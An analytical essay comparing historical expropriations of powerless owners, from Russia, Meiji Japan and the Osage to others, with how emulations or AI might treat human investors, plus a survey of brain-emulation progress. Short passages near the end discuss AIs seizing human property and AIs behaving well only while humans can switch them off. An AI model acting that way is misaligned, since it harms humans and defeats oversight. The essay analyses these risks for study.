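Assadi cites Russia's collapse after 1917 to argue that a society ruins itself by seizing property. Millidge cites the decline of the landed aristocracy to argue that owners can lose their position even if their property isn't seized. Human investors in an emulation economy would be rich, do no useful work and command no army. Several historical groups come close enough to that description to be worth comparing, though none fits it exactly.

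### Russia after 1917

When the Bolsheviks took power in October 1917, Russia's landlords, bankers and factory owners no longer had an army or police force to protect them. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) describes how quickly they lost their property. The new government immediately moved against the estates of the aristocracy and the church. It nationalised the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 it had taken over even workshops with one or two workers. It also took grain from peasants by force. Historians call this system war communism.

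Historians' estimates mostly support the figures Assadi gave for the resulting collapse in his AXRP interview. Harrison and Markevich give output by sector, Koenker's *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War* (1985) describes how the cities emptied, and Mironov (2017) covers wages.

| | Assadi's figure | Historians' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Down 80% | Large-scale industry down 83% from 1913 to 1920, or 77% from 1917 |
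| Grain harvest | Down 40% | All farm output down 50% from 1913 to 1920, or 37% from 1917 |
| Urban wages | Down about two thirds | Down about two thirds by 1920 (Mironov); money wages alone down 96% (Harrison and Markevich) |
| Population of Moscow and Petrograd | Down almost 60% | Down 62% from 1917 to 1920 (Koenker) |

The starting year matters because total output had already fallen by nearly a fifth between 1913 and 1917. Money wages fell furthest because factories had begun to pay workers in goods, which the workers bartered for food. Many people left the cities. Siegelbaum's *Depopulation of the Cities* reports that Petrograd had 406,000 industrial workers in January 1917 and 123,000 by mid-1920.

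Assadi's argument holds only if confiscation caused much of the collapse, but Russia was also fighting a civil war. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation was probably the first cause. Half of the total fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting and 12% less in provinces without any. However, 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Economies (Russian Empire)* (2014) judges that output was probably about as low in areas the Bolsheviks did not control, although few records survive from them. Confiscation was very likely a major cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the war.

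The Bolsheviks raised little money from the property they seized. They had expected the banks to hold large private fortunes they could spend at once, but what they found added little to the budget. Peasant communities kept most of the seized land, which won the government some loyalty but no revenue.

Much of the damage from the Bolshevik seizures came from taking property from people whose work the economy needed. Peasants who expected to lose any surplus grain stopped growing it. Factory owners and their managers fled, and the Bolsheviks had to build a new bureaucracy to run industry. Emulations that seized factories from human shareholders would already be running them, so they would lose no expertise.

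The recovery also weakens Assadi's case. In March 1921 the government let peasants sell their surplus again, and it soon allowed small private businesses. Most sectors were back at their 1913 level by about 1925. The economy recovered even though the state kept the banks, the railways and heavy industry and did not compensate the people who had lost their fortunes. Producers did need to know that they could keep what they made from then on.

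A rough calculation shows how strongly a similar collapse would deter emulations from seizing human property. Russia's economy grew by about 4% a year between 1885 and 1905. At that rate, output would have risen by 60% between 1913 and 1925. If a seizure reduced emulations' future output by the same proportion as Russia's shortfall in 1925, they would come out ahead only when humans owned more than about 38% of all wealth. The calculation leaves out the worst years between 1913 and 1925, when millions of people died.

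Foreign lenders are a closer match for passive investors. Russia borrowed $4.5 billion during the First World War, nearly all of it from Britain and France. The Soviet government repudiated the debt in 1918, and the Soviet Union made its first token repayment in 1987. Britain and France did not get their money back, even though both had sent troops into the Russian civil war.

The Soviet government lost its access to credit because it defaulted. In March 1920 it set aside roughly 40% of its gold reserve to start importing 5,000 locomotives and 100,000 freight wagons. It got no foreign loans and ran low on gold, so it abandoned the plan a year later, after ordering at most 1,700 locomotives. An emulation city that defaulted on human lenders would face a similar penalty only while humans still owned much of the capital it wanted to borrow.

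### Japan's samurai and their bonds

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warrior class, and with their families they made up 5 or 6% of a population of about 30 million. They lived on hereditary stipends, which their lords paid out of taxes on farmers. After the Meiji Restoration, the revolution of 1868, a new central government took over the stipends. Around 1873 the stipends cost up to half of the government's revenue, according to Samurai Archives, a reference site on Japanese history.

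*The Samurai Disestablished*, by Sakeda and Akita, describes how the Japanese government removed samurai stipends in stages. It first cut the stipends of samurai from defeated domains almost to subsistence level. In December 1873 it let samurai with small stipends exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, and about 95,000 did so within three years. In 1876 it made everyone who still had a stipend exchange it for bonds.

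| Yearly stipend | Value of the bonds | Interest | Yearly interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥1,000 or more, worst terms | 5 years' income | 5% | 25% |
| ¥1,000 or more, best terms | 7.5 years' income | 5% | 38% |
| Under ¥1,000, best terms | 14 years' income | 7% | 98% |

The richest samurai therefore lost between 62% and 75% of their yearly income, while some of the poorest lost almost nothing on paper. But earlier cuts had already left many small stipends too low to live on. In 1877 the government fought a major samurai rebellion, and the inflation that followed reduced what the fixed interest could buy.

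The government won, and the rebellion cost it far less than paying the stipends forever would have. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains why resistance was not stronger. The new rulers gave jobs in administration, education, finance and commerce to former samurai with money or skills, who were also the most able to lead a revolt. Many of the rest lost income, but could do little about it without capable leaders.

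Emulated rulers could likewise give good terms to the few human owners who had influential friends and poor terms to everyone else. Most human investors would have no skills that the rulers wanted, so they would resemble the samurai who received bonds but no job.

Some samurai thought the stipends were unfair. Abei Iwane, a former samurai in Fukushima, wrote an angry letter to his governor in 1874 because officials would not let him give up his stipend. He argued that anyone who receives unearned income for a day deprives somebody else of a day's labour. Only 10 to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to follow him. His argument would sound reasonable to an emulation that worked for a subsistence wage and paid rent to people who had never worked in its lifetime.

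### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, came closer than the samurai to living on investments. A 1906 law divided their land among 2,229 members but kept the oil and gas beneath it under common ownership. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the income. By the early 1920s, oil had made the Osage some of the richest people in the world per capita.

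The Osage did not control the courts or the federal government, which managed the oil income. Officials declared many Osage incompetent to handle money, and local courts appointed guardians for them, usually white businessmen or lawyers. In 1921 Congress limited adults who had been declared incompetent to $1,000 a quarter, however much their headrights earned. Many guardians overcharged their wards or stole from them. Other people murdered Osage to inherit their headrights, and at least two dozen died.

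The Osage kept legal title to their oil but lost money to the people who controlled their access to the income. Most of these people acted for private gain, under laws that were supposed to protect the owners. Human investors would similarly depend on emulated managers, lawyers and judges. A court could sincerely decide that someone needs a guardian because they think a thousand times more slowly than everyone else in the market.

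In 1925 Congress finally barred most outsiders from inheriting headrights, and in 2011 the federal government paid $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the Osage Nation's money and resources. Both remedies depended on a national government that was stronger than the local thieves and could be shamed or sued. Human owners would have no such protection if emulations also ran the national government.

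### Landowners overtaken by industrialists

Unlike the other groups, Millidge's landowners had political power and still declined. Revolutions destroyed them in some countries, but in many others they lost their position peacefully.

Part of Millidge's explanation is that landlords could judge how much a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn. They could therefore set farm rents high enough to take almost everything a tenant produced above subsistence. They charged industrialists something near the ordinary price of land, and the industrialists kept the rest of what they earned. Human owners would be in a similar position when they rented land or computers to emulated founders whose businesses they could not understand.

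Millidge calls the comparison an "intuition pump" and gives no figures for how much landowners lost. The comparison supports the claim that owners' share of wealth tends to shrink when the economy changes quickly, but it does not support any particular rate of decline or suggest that the landowners became poor.

Some landowners stayed extremely rich. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, acquired farmland west of London through a marriage in 1677. London grew over it, and the family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. The family kept this fortune after the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, even though almost all voters in the elections since then have been poorer than the duke. It owned land that the new economy needed, and it could collect rent without understanding its tenants' businesses.

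The Grosvenor family did not keep all its land. A 1967 law let many tenants buy the land under their houses, often for much less than its market value. The family's trustees challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986. The family's history is still fairly encouraging for humans who own sites in emulation cities, though the Grosvenors are well known because their success is unusual.

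### Groups that lost everything

Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of one group benefiting from seizing everything another group had. The island's people had lived in isolation for about 10,000 years when British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century. Within a few decades, the settlers took the island and killed many of its inhabitants, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died. People of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent still live in Tasmania.

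Assadi sees two differences between the Tasmanian case and his proposal for AI. The technological gap was enormous from the start, and the Tasmanians and the settlers had never shared a property system. He also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities. This is too strong, since the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with the remaining groups in the early 1830s and persuaded most of them to leave. The settlers wanted grazing land and needed nothing from the people who lived on it, so an agreement gave the Tasmanians little protection.

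Sharing institutions with white Americans did not save the Cherokee, whose lands included part of Georgia. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to encourage Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land. The Cherokee did so and set up a government modelled on the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and pursued their removal to what is now Oklahoma. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but this did not stop the removal.

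Assadi argues that this was irrational because it gave other nations good reason to distrust and fight the United States. He may be right about the country as a whole, but the settlers got the land, while soldiers and settlers further west suffered much of the resulting harm. A small gang of emulations would have the same incentive to seize human property.

Jefferson's alternative was not safe for owners either. Assadi describes it as a partly forced sale that would have left the Cherokee with perhaps a tenth of their land. He considers the plan economically rational but does not call it just.

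Uganda's Asian minority was useful to the economy and still lost its property. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asians, who owned much of its trade and industry, 90 days to leave. Soldiers and allies of the regime took over many of their businesses and ran them badly, and shortages followed. After Amin fell, the economic damage led later governments to invite the owners back and return many of their properties, but mostly in the 1990s, about twenty years after the expulsion.

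### Conquered elites who kept their property

Assadi points out that conquerors have often left much of a defeated people's property alone. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. According to Assadi, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that taxing the people would be better.

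The rulers of Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, submitted to British control around 1800. They kept their lands and titles and remained very rich for about 150 years, although the British could have removed them at any time. They lost their state only in 1948, after the British had left.

However, each of these groups was useful to its conquerors. Chinese farmers produced tax revenue, and local nobles and princes made a conquered country cheaper to govern. Retired human investors would do neither, though some emulated rulers might still need them as lenders.

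### Total seizure and partial loss

Most of the losses in these cases were partial. The samurai, the Osage, the landlords and the conquered nobles all kept some of what they had. Partial losses are probably even more common in history as a whole, because people are more likely to write about a confiscation than a century of taxes. For the same reason, these well-known cases cannot show how often governments take property from weak owners. Measuring that would also require counting the rich but powerless groups that kept their property.

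A partial loss can still be very large. Prices in Russia rose tenfold between 1913 and November 1917, so cash savings lost 90% of their value before the Bolsheviks confiscated anything. The Tsar and the governments that followed him had respected private property, but they printed money to pay for the war. By July 1921 prices were about 80,000 times their 1913 level, and cash savings were worthless.

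Human investors could recover from a partial loss, but not a total one, if the economy kept growing. An owner who lost 90% would be back at the original amount once the remaining wealth had grown tenfold.

### Whether integration protected owners

Hanson expects humans to be safer if they share laws, institutions and friendships with emulations. These cases give that view only weak support. The Tasmanians shared none of these with the settlers and fared worst. Uganda's Asians mostly lived apart from the African majority, and a dictator found them easy to single out.

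But Russian landlords shared a country, a church and a legal system with the peasants who took their estates. The Cherokee adopted American institutions and still lost their homeland. Marriage to outsiders sometimes exposed the Osage to murder. William Hale, a cattleman whose nephew had married an Osage woman, had several of her relatives killed so that she would inherit their headrights.

The samurai are the best evidence for Hanson's view. The men who abolished the stipends were samurai, mostly from the lower ranks, and had friends and relatives who depended on the payments. These ties did not stop them, but probably help explain why they paid compensation and ended the stipends in stages. Many of the Russians who seized land and factories had owned very little and had no such reason for restraint.

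Hanson's argument depends mainly on whether the people who could seize property have property of their own to protect. Emulations that can barely afford to exist look more like Russia's workers and peasants in this respect than like Japan's reformers. They would be closer to the reformers if enough of them could save for retirement.

### What a thousandfold difference in speed would change

In all of these cases, the owners lived at the same speed as the people who took their wealth. The samurai had seven years between the first general cuts and the compulsory exchange, long enough to learn a trade or enter politics. If emulations running at 1,000 times human speed spread the same reform over seven subjective years, human owners would have about two and a half days. The 90 days that Amin gave Uganda's Asians would be a little over two hours.

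Remedies could also come faster. The four years between the law that restricted Osage incomes and the law that protected their headrights would take about a day and a half of human time. But the Osage had those four years to hire lawyers, petition Congress and ask federal agents to investigate. Human owners would have to rely on emulations to do this for them, and might not learn of the theft or the trial until both were over.

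## How near brain emulation is, and what changes if other AI comes first

Hanson's scenario requires brain emulations to arrive before other machines can do most human work. By late 2026, researchers had mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly but only about a millionth of a human one. Other AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected in 2016, so human investors may well face an economy run by AI that wasn't copied from human brains.

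### What researchers have mapped and simulated

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results for five species.

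| Species | Neurons | Connectome | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | Crawls in a realistic zigzag |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Predicts how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with corrections under way | Reproduces some eye and swimming movements |
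| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Simplified networks of nearly human size, without any person's wiring |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the newest large map, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly.

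The roundworm shows that a connectome, the map of connections between neurons, is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the worm's first complete connectome in 1986, but nobody has emulated the animal yet. A scientist interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons and found that the signals often did not follow the wiring.

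Fly simulations have gone further. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the model's behavioural accuracy as 91%. However, the model cannot form memories because its connections never change. An emulated lawyer with this limitation could not learn the facts of a new case.

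Another team connected a fly's wiring to a detailed model of its body, including all 96 leg muscles. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns like those of living flies, according to 许's (2026) report from a neuroscience conference, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. This is better evidence than lifelike walking because it compares neural activity in the model with neural activity in the animal.

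Lifelike walking is very weak evidence that a simulation reproduces an animal's brain. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly, although no such animal exists. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined popular demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games. Most of those with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly that seemed to play Beat Saber had mostly learned a single music track.

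A model that matches only a person's past behaviour is likely to fail in new situations, which matters even to an employer who doesn't care how an emulation works as long as it does the job. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

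### The cost of scanning and running a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with a estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites that estimate as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Newer software makes far fewer tracing errors, so proofreading should get much cheaper. Hanson's economy would need about a thousand human scans.

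Researchers also don't know what a scan has to capture. Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection between neurons but little of its chemistry, which affects how strongly it transmits signals. Nobody has recorded the activity of all the neurons of any animal at once, so modellers lack the data to work out the missing properties. Models also usually leave out most of the chemicals that alter how groups of neurons behave.

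Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 of the 288-gigabyte chips they mention. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, an emulation would cost at least $13,000 an hour, or $118 million a year. The price would have to halve about 16 times to reach the $2,000 a year used in earlier examples, which would take 32 years at the rate in Hanson's growth model. A simpler brain model might need much less memory but might leave out something essential.

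### When neuroscientists expect a human emulation

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed specialists in the physical basis of memory and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 who responded, 230 finished the survey.

The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version". Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

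| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The researchers also asked whether an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40% if scientists had a perfectly preserved brain and recordings only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells. Only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of a human ever being emulated below 10%.

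Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. Respondents had to choose from a list of dates that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the median for humans is very rough. Researchers who work on emulation tend to expect it sooner. Schons guesses that, on optimistic assumptions, the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, says it is likely a few decades away.

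### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In 2016 Hanson guessed that emulations would take roughly a century, which is close to the neuroscientists' median. His estimate that other AI was centuries away has held up much worse. The AI researchers he had informally asked typically said their own fields had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside formal surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. For emulation, though, Hanson relied on a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as it attracted more money. Hanson had argued that extra funding brings disproportionately little progress, but the study he cited was about crops.

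Alexander added that engineers rarely copy biology. They built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings. In 2016 AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while emulation researchers were still struggling to make an emulated worm move.

The following decade has strongly favoured Alexander's side. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all underestimated it.

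AI has not yet replaced most workers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two researchers about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 85 years before the neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation.

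Hanson still presents the emulation scenario, but he has also described a broader one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects AI to dominate the next economy, perhaps as emulations or perhaps in "more alien forms". In another defence of the book, he raised to 80% his estimate of the chance that it would be a useful guide. That estimate applies only after emulations become as cheap as an ordinary worker, so other AI succeeding first would not refute it.

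He argued that jobs vary too much for one kind of software to take over all of them, and that human minds combine knowledge in ways that would be very expensive to rebuild. He thought the book would stay relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income. But a single AI model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so the variety of jobs alone is less likely to keep emulations employed.

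### What changes for wages and investments

If AI does the work first, emulations will have to compete with it on cost. Suppose an AI can do an hour's work for five cents, while an emulation costs 23 cents an hour to run. No client would pay the emulation more than five cents, so it would lose at least 18 cents an hour. Cheaper computers would not close the gap, because they would lower the AI's costs too. The emulation would need a more efficient brain model, a subsidy or clients who wanted a human mind.

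Biological humans would lose their wages whether emulations or other AI came first. The copying argument applies to any worker that a factory can reproduce, and an AI model is at least as easy to copy as an emulation. Hanson's growth model does not depend on what kind of machine replaces labour, and Binder's and Restrepo's estimates are already about AI. The calculation of the human share also stays the same, since it depends only on returns, spending and total growth.

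Hanson expects humans to retire all at once, because a working emulation could take almost any job its original could do. If other AI comes first, people might lose their wages at different times, because AI improves unevenly. Erdil expects that by next year it will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, long after it learned to write software. Programmers might therefore lose their wages years before plumbers do. They would have to live on their investments before the economy was growing fast, while plumbers would have longer to save.

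Ownership would also be simpler at first. AI systems are property today, and people feel less moral concern for them than for copies of human brains. Unless AIs gain the right to own property, as Assadi proposes, they cannot reduce the human share by saving, and the main dispute will be over which humans own them. Christiano's argument that initial shares might last also fits trainable AI better than emulations.

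### Owners without human allies

Hanson's argument from shared law covers AI too, but several of the reasons behind it apply only to emulations. AIs would have no human relatives and no memory of living in a human body. They might never want to retire, so human owners could not count on retired workers as allies. An AI that owned nothing would also lack the motive of protecting its own property.

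If other AI comes first, Shulman's argument about superorganisms becomes stronger. A copy clan has to find a person who will accept deletion and whose loyalties hold up in tests, but a developer can run millions of copies of one AI model that has no human fear of death. Hanson expected about a thousand clans to keep one another in check, whereas a few AI models might do most of the work.

AI developers have one advantage over the builders of emulations, which is that they can change an AI's behaviour through training. In Patel's interview, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumbered, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. An AI's good behaviour while humans can still switch it off is weak evidence of how it would behave once humans depended on it.

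Alexander expected inhuman AI but still thought people could live off their investments, at least for a while. On Slate Star Codex, he imagined algorithm-run companies trading with one another while humans lived comfortably in separate communities. He accepted Hanson's reasons for thinking owners could survive in such an economy, but those reasons are weaker without the human ties that emulations would have.

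### How an emulation economy could still arise

AI might bring emulations much sooner than neuroscientists expected in 2024. It already traces neurons and speeds up work with finished brain maps. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a graduate student used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the new male fly connectome fly around in the game *Minecraft* two days after the connectome was published. The map had taken ten years to make and required 44 person-years of proofreading.

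AI could take over the proofreading, but laboratories would still have to preserve, slice and image tissue, and test their models on animals. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across so many steps, because the main bottlenecks are physical. Even if AI shortened the wait from a century to a few years, the first emulations would enter an economy where AI already did most of the work.

Emulations would dominate that economy only if something held other AI back. AI progress might stall below human ability while neuroscience kept advancing. Or governments might restrict AI but allow emulations, perhaps because they trusted human minds more. Such a restriction would be as hard to enforce worldwide as limits on copying.

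Some people might pay to become emulations in the hope of living longer, even if emulations could not earn a living. Someone would need $40,000 invested at a 5% return to cover a running cost of $2,000 a year, or about $2.4 billion to cover the lower estimate of the running cost on today's hardware. These emulations would be passive investors too. Unlike the workers in Hanson's scenario, they would depend on the same property rights as biological humans from the day they started running.
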